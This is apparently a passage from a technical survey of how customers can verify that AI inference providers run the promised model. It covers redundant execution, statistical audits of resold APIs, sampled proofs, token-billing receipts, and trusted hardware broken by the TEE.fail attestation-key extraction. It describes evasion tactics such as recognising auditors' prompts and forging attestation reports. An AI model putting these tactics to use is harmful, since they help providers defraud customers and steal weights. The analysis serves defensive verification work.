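Suppose rerunning a request costs c, catching a cheat earns R, and a share x of answers are false. Checking is profitable only if x is greater than c/R. Below that rate, nobody has a reason to check, so cheating can settle at around c/R. A larger reward lowers this rate but never brings it to zero. If rerunning costs one cent and the reward is ten dollars, about one answer in a thousand would be false.

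Verde largely avoids the dilemma by paying both providers to do the whole job, so disagreements show up without anyone having to look for them. Designs that check only some answers have to pay people to look for errors. TAO adds random audits funded by users' fees. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a verifiable inference service in which small random groups rerun some requests for minor rewards, also funded by fees. These groups cannot take anyone's stake, so a suspicious result has to go to a formal challenge.

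A paid checker may approve everything without doing the work. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for inference on many independent computers, requires each checker to commit to the numbers it computed before it learns which of them it must reveal. A checker that computed nothing would have nothing valid to reveal. Checking jobs also look the same as ordinary ones, so a provider cannot work carefully only on the checks. But a lazy checker could still copy the numbers from another checker that did the work, particularly if one company runs both.

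Payments can also bias the verdict. In TAO's formulas, a committee member earns a fee for finding the provider innocent and a share of the provider's stake for finding it guilty. Unless the two amounts are equal, members have a financial interest in the verdict.

### When all the hired parties collude

If both of Verde's providers return the same false answer, the client accepts it because there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they return different false answers, the referee rejects one but still accepts the other.

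Choosing providers at random makes this less likely. If one group secretly controls a fifth of the providers, it gets both places on a job about 4 per cent of the time. Hiring a third provider reduces the chance that the group gets every place to 0.8 per cent, and raises the cost by half. These figures assume a large pool of providers. Arun and colleagues also warn that providers in the same data centre may fail together, even if they are all honest.

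In EigenAI, a committee decides formal challenges. Members vote in proportion to their stakes, and taking a provider's stake requires a two-thirds majority. A group with more than a third of the votes can therefore keep any of its members from losing their stake, and a group with two-thirds can take an honest provider's stake. Members rerun the request inside sealed hardware, which makes false votes harder but also requires trusting the chip maker.

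Stakes do little to deter a conspiracy that includes everyone. According to *Too Late to Slash* (2026), a study of blockchain validators, if validators can find out without risk who is willing to join an attack, there is nothing to punish until the group is large enough to succeed. The usual argument for stakes is that this search is risky, so a would-be attacker will not look for accomplices. Two providers who recognise each other on the same job are in a similar position to validators who can search safely.

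TAO addresses collusion by letting outsiders challenge results. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the model, and if they catch a cheat, they win part of the cheat's stake. Conspirators therefore have to worry about outsiders as well as each other. This works only if the weights are available to outsiders or the owner shares them with approved checkers.

Gains from outside the system are harder to deal with. The g in the formula usually stands for the computing cost the provider avoids, but a provider whose answer settles a prediction market could also bet on the false answer, and the system's designer would not know how much it had bet. Yao and colleagues argue that manipulating an answer within the tolerance is not worthwhile, because working out the changes costs far more than the provider earns for the job. That is true only if the provider has nothing else to gain. A briber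 might also get a false answer for much less than the providers' stakes. If the providers all lie in the same way, they expect to lose nothing unless somebody exposes them, so the bribe only has to outweigh that risk.

When answers are worth a lot of money, the client can have every one checked and pay out only after the dispute period ends. A lie exposed before then earns nothing, however large the side bet. But this doubles the computation and delays payment, and Shang and colleagues note that many services pay immediately to avoid such delays. It also requires at least one honest party with a copy of the model, which no deposit can guarantee.

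## Checking which model sits behind a paid service

Two providers can check each other's work only if both have the weights. Someone who pays for a hosted model usually deals with one provider, which can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy of the promised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) calls this model substitution. One of its examples is a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs Llama-3.1-70B, which has about a sixth as many weights. Since full proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer, auditors have looked for checks that need less.

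### What auditors have found

Open models are the easiest to audit, because an auditor can run the genuine weights and compare the answers. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company, covering four versions of Meta's Llama and nine companies. At 11 endpoints, the distribution of answers differed from that of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's four endpoints failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, but the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

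A failed test does not prove that a company swapped the model. On one set of prompts, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the genuine model's about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the sample answers suggest that Perplexity's wording just varied less, which different settings for choosing tokens could have caused. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that affect a model's output.

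Resellers of closed models look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team audited 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, using crafted prompts whose replies act as a fingerprint of the model. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint test, and three more deviated substantially from the official models. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash service answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the model that each of the three resellers sold under that name answered about 37 per cent correctly.

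Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that their rates cannot be generalized to the other 14 services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so a cheated customer would have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

The test that Gao and colleagues used needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, with the same settings, and collects several answers from each. The software then scores how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). It computes

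average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer, and the reference model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. The service runs a different model that gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

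With only a few samples, chance can produce a gap. The auditor can allow for this by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one. If that happens in fewer than, say, 1 per cent of splits, the auditor concludes that the two models differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues detected alterations such as quantisation in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. Auditing a real endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The test also detected when someone had briefly trained the model further, even on unrelated material.

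The test can only detect a difference between two sets of answers, so it needs a reference set. Zhang and colleagues could use the official services as references when checking resellers. But when checking the official provider of a closed model, the only available reference is that provider's own earlier output. Comparing against it can reveal a change, but not whether the provider was serving the promised model to begin with.

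### Small differences and recognised questions

Slight compression is hard to detect because it barely changes the probabilities. If quantisation moves the example's probabilities from 80 and 20 per cent to 79 and 21, the result falls from 0.18 to 0.0002, and the auditor needs far more samples to distinguish it from chance. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from 8-bit copies, but their accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers reached about 98 per cent when telling apart unrelated models, and around 80 per cent for larger and smaller models from the same series.

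Standard exams are not much help in detecting a substituted model either. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B scored 77.84 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, and the original scored 78.17 per cent. Even when the scores are this close, the customer is overpaying, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation may affect a model's safety in ways that exam scores do not show.

A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it diverts a share s of them to another model, the gap in probabilities is multiplied by s and the test's result by s². At 20 per cent, the result is a twenty-fifth of its original size. This fits what Cai and colleagues found with 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-weight models. When the copy gave a fifth of the answers, the test detected it about 5 per cent of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate they had allowed. With smaller models, the test detected the copy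 less than 20 per cent of the time even when it gave every answer, a much weaker result than the median that Gao and colleagues reported. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem for resellers with a test that also estimates the share of diverted requests, evaluated on 16 models from ten families.

The most damaging countermeasure is to recognise the auditor. A provider can compare incoming prompts with well-known exam questions, send matches to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Writing new prompts avoids this, but the equality test needs several answers to each prompt, and repeated prompts also suggest an audit. Asking the model what it is works even less well, because it can rarely report its own size correctly and the provider can use the system prompt to tell it to give a different name.

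Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, which gives an auditor with the genuine weights much stronger evidence than the text alone. Rounding still causes small differences between the service's probabilities and the auditor's, especially when the two run different software. A provider can also stop publishing the probabilities. Four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 published none.

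### How many checks are enough

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers instead of comparing large samples. Suppose each check has a probability q of exposing a cheating provider. The provider survives one check with probability 1 − q and k independent checks with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If the provider substitutes the model on 5 per cent of requests and a check always recognises a substituted answer, the chance q that a random check catches a substitution is 0.05. Sixty random checks then catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. At a substitution rate of 0.1 per cent, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/q checks. This number does not depend on how many requests the service handles, so the checks make up a smaller share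 of a large provider's traffic.

If three thousand checks all come back clean, the provider is probably cheating on less than 0.1 per cent of requests. With a billion requests a day, it could still be cheating on almost a million of them.

If a check can miss a substituted answer, q is the substitution rate multiplied by the chance that the check detects the substitution. If a check wrongly accuses an honest provider 1 per cent of the time, 60 checks have about a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Because checks can be repeated, a check that misses most cheating can still be useful, provided it almost never accuses an honest provider.

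### Opening a few paths

In the sampled check by Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier follows a random path through the trace, meaning the committed intermediate numbers of the computation, and compares it with a public commitment to the weights. The path starts at a random number in the output. If a_j is that number, the verifier checks that

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the a_i are the numbers that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The verifier next picks one of the a_i at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back through the layers to the input.

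Checking isolated numbers would be simpler, but the team found that the differences between two models tend to show up only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even with the wrong model. Checking a path avoids this problem because the path crosses every layer, and it ends at the input, which the client already knows.

The team tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs. They substituted the second model's numbers into the first along random paths and measured how far the results were from the correct ones. They also ran similar tests with versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. Every path they tested in both experiments showed a clear difference.

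The researchers also tried to forge traces that would pass, for instance by adjusting the intermediate numbers step by step to fit a false output. None of these attempts succeeded across millions of paths. In one attack on the language model, they swapped the most and least likely tokens and tried to construct a matching trace. This also failed, but the swap was a drastic change, and swapping two tokens with nearly equal probabilities would presumably be easier to hide.

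The provider only has to hash the trace and open a few entries, so proving takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for full proofs. The proofs are moderately larger. The openings also reveal some of the weights, so the method in its current form does not suit a model whose weights must stay secret.

The guarantee is also much weaker than that of a full proof. The experiments support what the team calls other-model soundness, meaning the check catches a provider that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real trace. Full soundness would cover a provider that invents any trace it likes, which the team leaves as an open problem for language models. If a provider alters a single number in a layer of N numbers, a random path finds the change with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, a verifier would need more than 12,000 paths to have a 95 per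 cent chance of finding it.

### Auditing requests in disguise

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests instead of parts of a computation. The provider first commits to the full-precision model. With each answer, it commits to the scores from which it chose each token, or enough of them to repeat the choice. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

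To answer the audit, the provider runs the same text through the full-precision model and proves how far the two sets of scores differ. The second run has to follow the tokens in the original answer. Otherwise, a near-tie between two candidate tokens could make the texts diverge and the comparison useless.

Rounding makes even an honest provider's scores differ a little, but a cheating provider's differ more. The team measured the distance between the two sets of token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 per cent of tokens when the provider used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 1.7 per cent when it used an 8-bit copy, and 11 per cent when it substituted Llama-3 8B.

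The team then set thresholds that should flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000. At these thresholds, the audit flagged between 42 and 99 per cent of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of those answered by an 8-bit copy. The team extrapolated the false-alarm rate statistically, because it had only a few thousand requests and none of the honest ones was flagged.

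Even a 1 per cent detection rate can be enough to catch a provider. If the provider uses the 8-bit copy for a tenth of its requests, q is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent, and about 3,000 audits will catch it with 95 per cent probability. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three flags in 3,000 daily audits. The chance of catching this provider on any one day then falls to about 35 per cent, but its chance of going undetected for a month is around two in a million.

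Logging and committing to the scores slows the service by 1 per cent or less. Proving an answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which is practical only because so few requests need a proof. The prototype produces its proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, although according to the abstract the method needs no trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted execution environment, but with more overhead.

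The scheme assumes that the provider cannot tell the auditor from a customer before it answers. The auditor is easier to disguise here than in a black-box test because it does not have to repeat prompts. But the provider would recognize an auditor that always used the same account.

### Proving a few layers

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, combine sampling with the kind of proof that DeepProve produces. They divide the model into chunks, and the provider commits to the numbers that pass between chunks. The provider then proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, and a few others chosen at random. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method in its inference network.

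For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them, and the proof was about a fifteenth of the size. In the largest test, proving five of Llama-2-70B's 163 chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof without the weights took 46 seconds. But running the whole-number version of the model on at most eight tokens took 13.5 hours, so the test shows only that a proof at that scale is possible.

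In the 70B test, three of the five chunks were drawn at random from 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, one audit has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9 per cent, of finding it. By the detection formula, 37 independent audits of the same kind of cheating would have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, and 160 would have a 95 per cent chance.

If the random choice of which chunks to check comes from a hash of the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can retry until the choice misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, and with the 70B settings a dishonest provider would usually succeed on the first try. The random choice must therefore come from an auditor or a public source of randomness after the provider has committed, and the provider must get only one commitment per request.

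Proving 12 requests together cuts the proving time from 99 to about 15 seconds per request. However, all 12 share one random draw, so they count as one audit in the formula.

### When one answer matters

Random sampling is well suited to catching a provider that cheats to save money, because such a provider has to skip a lot of work and do so often. If it runs a smaller model, most of the trace will conflict with the promised weights. Opening even a few random steps is then likely to reveal a false one, and the provider is very unlikely to escape repeated audits.

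Checking random chunks offers much less protection to someone who depends on a single answer, such as a bank deciding on a large loan. A provider that wants to falsify that answer, rather than save computation, can do nearly all the work honestly and falsify one step. If the verifier opens three random chunks out of 161, it would miss a single false chunk 98 per cent of the time. To find it with 95 per cent probability, the verifier would have to open 153 chunks, which is almost a full proof. Lim and Yong point out that their trace has no error-correcting code that would turn one false step into many.

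Auditing random requests gives the bank even less assurance. In IMMACULATE, the auditor checks the answers to its own questions, so a clean record is evidence of the provider's general behaviour, but nobody has checked the answer the bank received. Penalties would again have to be very large. Lim and Yong calculate that with a detection rate of 3/161, the penalty must be more than 53.7 times the provider's gain from cheating, even if every request is audited.

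The bank's best option is to pay for a stronger check of that one answer. Lim and Yong's system can prove every chunk using the original commitments if the provider has kept the trace. They have not tried this with the 70B model. For an open model, the bank could instead hire a second provider and a referee.

### Counting the tokens on the bill

A provider can run the right model and still overcharge. Services usually charge by the token, and many models generate long intermediate reasoning that customers pay for but never see. If the provider bills for 5,000 hidden tokens when the model generated only 3,000, the visible answer is the same, so no test of that answer can reveal the overcharge.

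IMMACULATE includes the token count in what the provider must prove. Guo and colleagues treat invented tokens as extra steps that the promised model never took, which makes overbilling a special case of model substitution. They argue this mathematically but did not test it experimentally.

AI agents often send their requests through a broker, which chooses a provider and bills the user. The broker could also overcharge the user. If an agent made one cheap call and one expensive call, the broker could list the receipt for the expensive call twice and leave out the cheap one. Both entries would be genuine and the total would add up, so checking each receipt separately would miss the fraud.

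*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a protocol called TokenProv. Each time a request passes from the agent's software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign a record of it. The auditor then requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider accepted, and recalculates the bill. If the broker omits a call, anyone else who kept the signed record can submit it, but if nobody does, the auditor will not know about the call.

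With signed receipts, the system ran at 94.4 to 107.4 per cent of its normal speed across five models, and the figures above 100 are probably noise. But a signed receipt shows only what the provider claims to have counted. To tie the count to the computation, the provider needs either a trusted execution environment or a cryptographic proof. It can put off the proof until someone asks for an audit, as long as it commits to the necessary data in the receipt. In a test with eight calls, putting off the proof reduced the delay from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. The auditor also rejected all 1,600 fraudulent submissions that the team devised.

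A provider that registers a needlessly wordy model can charge for every token and still pass the audit, because the audit checks whether the count is accurate, not whether the tokens were necessary.

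## Sealed hardware and the TEE.fail attack

Random audits leave most answers unchecked, and full proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer. A trusted execution environment can cover every answer with a few per cent more computation. The provider can keep its weights secret and continue using its ordinary floating-point software. But everyone has to trust the chips and anyone with physical access to them.

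### How attestation works on an AI server

A current AI server combines processors from Intel or AMD with up to eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips. The processor runs the provider's software in a confidential virtual machine, which it isolates from the rest of the server and whose memory it encrypts. The chips also encrypt the data they send each other. Before anyone entrusts a secret to this machine, it goes through attestation:

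1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each graphics chip, which never exposes the key to software. Intel and AMD processors sign with keys derived from their own built-in secrets. The manufacturers issue certificates for the matching public keys.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its firmware version and a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report. The graphics chips sign reports of their own.
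4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, checks that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the expected values. Intel's *Attestation Services* describes the public service that supplies Intel's certificates and revocation lists.
5. If everything matches, the model's owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.

According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

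To know which model gave an answer, a customer must also be able to link the signed report to the connection and to the model's weights. The software can put its public key in the report, and the customer uses that key to set up a connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The weights usually arrive after the processor has taken the measurement, so the measured software must check their hash before loading them. If it does, and the hardware works as designed, every answer on that connection came from those weights.

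### From a measurement to source code

The measurement is only a hash, so a customer also needs to find out what the software does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same bytes, and therefore the same measurement. In 2017 the messaging service Signal began using attestation for the feature that finds which of a user's contacts have accounts. As *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* explains, Signal's app checked that the server was running the expected open-source code.

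A provider that frequently updates its software must publish new measurements just as frequently, and a dishonest provider could approve a special version for a single victim. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, by recording the measurement of every release in a transparency log. The phone checks a server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. The user's device therefore decides which servers are acceptable, and *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes this as the part of the design that matters.

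Apple could send one user's requests to altered software only by logging that software where researchers could find it, or by showing the user's phone a false log. Apple publishes the finished software for researchers to inspect, but releases the source code of only some components, so outsiders cannot rebuild all of it. Apple also makes the phone, the checking program and the server's chips. The design therefore protects users much better against a rogue employee or an intruder than against Apple as a whole.

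The large cloud companies offer less. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an author at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware, compares them. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, along with signed measurements of it, but not its source code. Microsoft has published the source code of its equivalent layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches it. On Google's service, the host also supplies configuration tables containing code that the virtual machine will run. Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so a measurement can match even when they contain something harmful.

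Outsiders know even less about the graphics chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the public information fragmented and incomplete. Only one component of the system was open source, and the researchers had to speculate about some of the others.

Few customers could do this checking themselves. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose services that would validate attested software and endorse it for everyone else, but customers would then have to trust those services.

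Even a full match has limits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct. The measurement also does not cover anything the software accepts later, so if the provider can change the system prompt after startup, the report does not show which prompt the model received.

### What the protection costs

The best figures from outside NVIDIA come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with the protection on and off on one server with eight B200 chips. With it on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent.

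Those results required some tuning, and with serving software as shipped, the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent. The graphics chips calculate as fast as before, but the processor must encrypt each command it sends them, which raises the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In an artificial test that sent 181 commands for each token, generation took 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the penalty fell to 4 per cent.

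NVIDIA measured a newer chip, the B300, running a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. Throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA's figures are slightly worse than the best independent ones, which makes both more believable.

### Forged reports from genuine chips

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign its attestation reports. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

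The team extracted keys from fully patched Intel machines, which Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate". With such a key, they could use an unprotected computer to sign a report describing any software, and the report would pass verification.

The team then ran two AI tools, one of them a chat interface for language models, without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. Customers rely on the processor's report to know that trusted software is communicating with the graphics chip in the same server. Once the team could forge that report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking an NVIDIA chip.

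The team also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These chips include a feature that hides encrypted memory from the software that manages the server, but it does not protect against someone who can observe the memory hardware.

A provider with a stolen key could sell access to an expensive attested model while running a cheap one. It could also obtain the decryption key for a developer's secret weights and keep a copy of the weights. It would need to attack only one machine, because the stolen key can sign reports for any number of unprotected servers. A verifier might notice thousands of servers using one chip's identity, but only if somebody compared the reports.

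### The protection that server chips gave up

Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to deterministic memory encryption. The processor encrypts each piece of data using a secret key and the data's address in memory. If it writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times.

Suppose an address holds either "yes" or "no", and an observer sees the encrypted values A, B, A. Without the encryption key, the observer can still tell that the first and third values are equal. If the observer learns from another source that the first was "yes", the third must be "yes" too. A program that handles a secret key produces many such repetitions, and an observer can use them to recover that key without breaking the cipher.

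An earlier version of Intel's technology, for personal computers, mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. It also detected altered memory and old data put back in place of new. Intel dropped these protections to support larger memories. According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier version supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte on servers. The processor would have to keep a changing value for every 64-byte line of memory, protect those values from tampering and check them whenever it reads memory. There are about 8 million lines in 512 MB and about 17 billion in a terabyte.

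Different attacks exploit different lost protections. TEE.fail only reads the encrypted data, so checks for tampering would not have stopped it. WireTap, which overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed a month earlier, targets an older type of memory and likewise exploits repetition in the encrypted data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes several addresses refer to the same place in memory, so it also exploits the missing checks. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the devices for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

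### Why a valid signature cannot reveal a stolen key

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who send encrypted weights to a customer's own servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs a list of conditions that the hardware and software must meet. The server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a program that holds the decryption key. The server's attestation then ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary encryption key. If the certificates, revocation status and measurements pass its checks, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested software can read it.

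A server cannot replay yesterday's report, because that report contains yesterday's challenge, and an eavesdropper cannot use the broker's reply without the matching temporary key. But an attacker who has extracted a signing key can answer a new challenge with a new report that contains the approved measurement and the attacker's own temporary key. The broker will then send the attacker the key to the weights.

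A better signature scheme would not help. To check a signature, the verifier computes

Verify(public key, report, signature)

and accepts or rejects the result. Whether the secret key is still inside the chip or on a thief's laptop, the same report can have the same valid signature. The function's inputs contain no information about where the secret key is, so no amount of checking can extract it. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and points to the research on physical attacks.

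A revocation list helps only once someone knows about the theft, which may go unnoticed because the original key still works after a thief copies it. The standard also lets the developer withdraw access later, which would stop an honest customer's server from receiving the decryption key again but wouldn't stop a thief who has already decrypted the weights from using them.

The standard's public tests do not address the problem either. The 91 checks use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips, so they test only the protocol's logic. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

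### Is physical access out of scope?

The chip makers say that TEE.fail falls outside the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. On the earlier attacks, Intel explained that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against people with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers physical attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* even argues that the attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

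The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many companies have advertised enclaves as protection against physical access. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and gives similar claims by Meta and Signal. Eight months after TEE.fail, Asad and Grunseid still listed someone with physical access among the threats that confidential computing removes.

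Intel and AMD are right that they documented the exclusion of physical attacks, and the technology still makes other attacks much harder for a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system or for another customer on the same machine. But a user who wants proof that the provider is running the promised model is usually worried about the provider. A provider that owns the servers can open them, so the exclusion removes the main guarantee for that user.

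Even a provider that owns its servers would have some difficulty attacking them physically. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that such an attack inside a large, guarded data centre would involve several people, any of whom might talk. The author worries more about quiet methods, such as a secret government order to the cloud company. Guards and cameras protect customers against outsiders and lone employees, but much less against a decision by the provider itself.

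The attack is also quick. It takes three minutes according to a news report that Schneier quotes, and about 15 minutes according to the Ritual author. A technician with a legitimate reason to open the server could carry it out in either time.

### Proving where a machine is

A signature cannot show whether its key has been stolen, so most responses to TEE.fail are attempts to establish that the machine is somewhere safe. An ordinary attestation report does not include the machine's location. The Ritual author notes that anyone with a suitable machine could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

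*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes, as a remedy, that the organisation running the data centre sign a certificate for each of its processors. The certificate contains the processor's unique identifier, which also appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The verifier checks the ordinary report, then checks that the identifier appears in one of the organisation's certificates. In Sakurai's tests, this added about five milliseconds.

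The method works even against someone who has extracted a key from his own machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to his chip, which is not on the organisation's list. But it assumes that nobody attacked an approved machine. If a supplier extracted the key before delivering the server, its forged reports would carry an approved identifier. Sakurai leaves such attacks out of scope, but suggests resetting the machine's identity when it arrives.

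Intel is developing a similar system. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a statement, signed by the owner or another issuer, that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. The draft has no built-in way to withdraw a statement, so the buyer of a second-hand server could benefit from the previous owner's reputation for years. According to Sakurai, Intel ships the system with its attestation software, but it works only for Intel processors. AMD has a version for cloud companies that have registered with it.

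Other proposals try not to rely on the operator's word alone. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties the confidential virtual machine to a separate security chip in the server, so that an attacker cannot combine evidence from different machines. The team tested it on Google's servers. Sakurai objects that the separate chip adds its own vulnerabilities and takes about half a second to produce a report. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that don't necessarily trust one another, keeps a joint list of machines and their locations. So far it relies on people inspecting each machine in person, which would be hard in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

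These methods work well when the customer distrusts strangers but trusts the data centre, as with blockchain networks that once admitted anyone with a valid attestation. The Ritual author found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards. But if a customer distrusts an AI company that runs its models in its own data centre, a certificate from that company confirms only that the company holds the machine. An independent data-centre operator would help, as long as the AI company's staff could not get to the machines.

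### Fixes and new flaws in 2026

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor already in use, cannot change the memory encryption. A complete fix therefore requires new chips, and in September 2026 Sakurai did not consider waiting for them realistic.

Some existing Intel processors can at least detect tampering with memory. Intel (2025) describes an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each line of memory. An attacker who altered a line and guessed the value would succeed about once in 268 million attempts. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The check values take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, which makes it less reliable.

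The mode does not address TEE.fail, because the underlying encryption is still deterministic, which lets an observer recognise repeated data. The check value also does not appear to include anything that changes over time, so if an attacker restores an old line of memory along with its old check value, it should still pass.

In a newer attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Milan was the first generation to support the current version of AMD's technology.

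AMD designed these chips so that a firmware update could restore security after a break-in. In simplified form, the chip hashes a root secret 245 times and gives the result to firmware version 10, then hashes it once more for version 9. An intruder in version 9 cannot reverse that last hash to get version 10's value, so they cannot sign reports as version 10. But anyone who has the root secret can compute every version's value. Shen and Qin could therefore forge reports claiming any firmware version, including ones that fix the flaws they had used.

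This attack requires full control of the host's software, including the ability to replace its firmware. A server's operator normally has that control, and AMD's threat model explicitly covers it, so AMD cannot dismiss this as a physical attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, and customers can refuse reports from that generation.

Customers who distrust every operator can hire several and compare their answers, as in Verde. This works well for a public model, but every operator holds the weights, so each added operator increases the risk that a secret model is stolen. If five operators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is about three in ten million, but the chance that at least one is corrupt and could steal the weights is about 23 per cent.

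## Proving how a model was trained

A proof, a referee or a sealed chip can show which weights produced an answer, but not how the developer got those weights. A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained on pirated books, and a client who pays a company to adapt a model may want to know whether the company did all the work. The finished weights contain very little evidence about either question.

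### Why the weights are not enough

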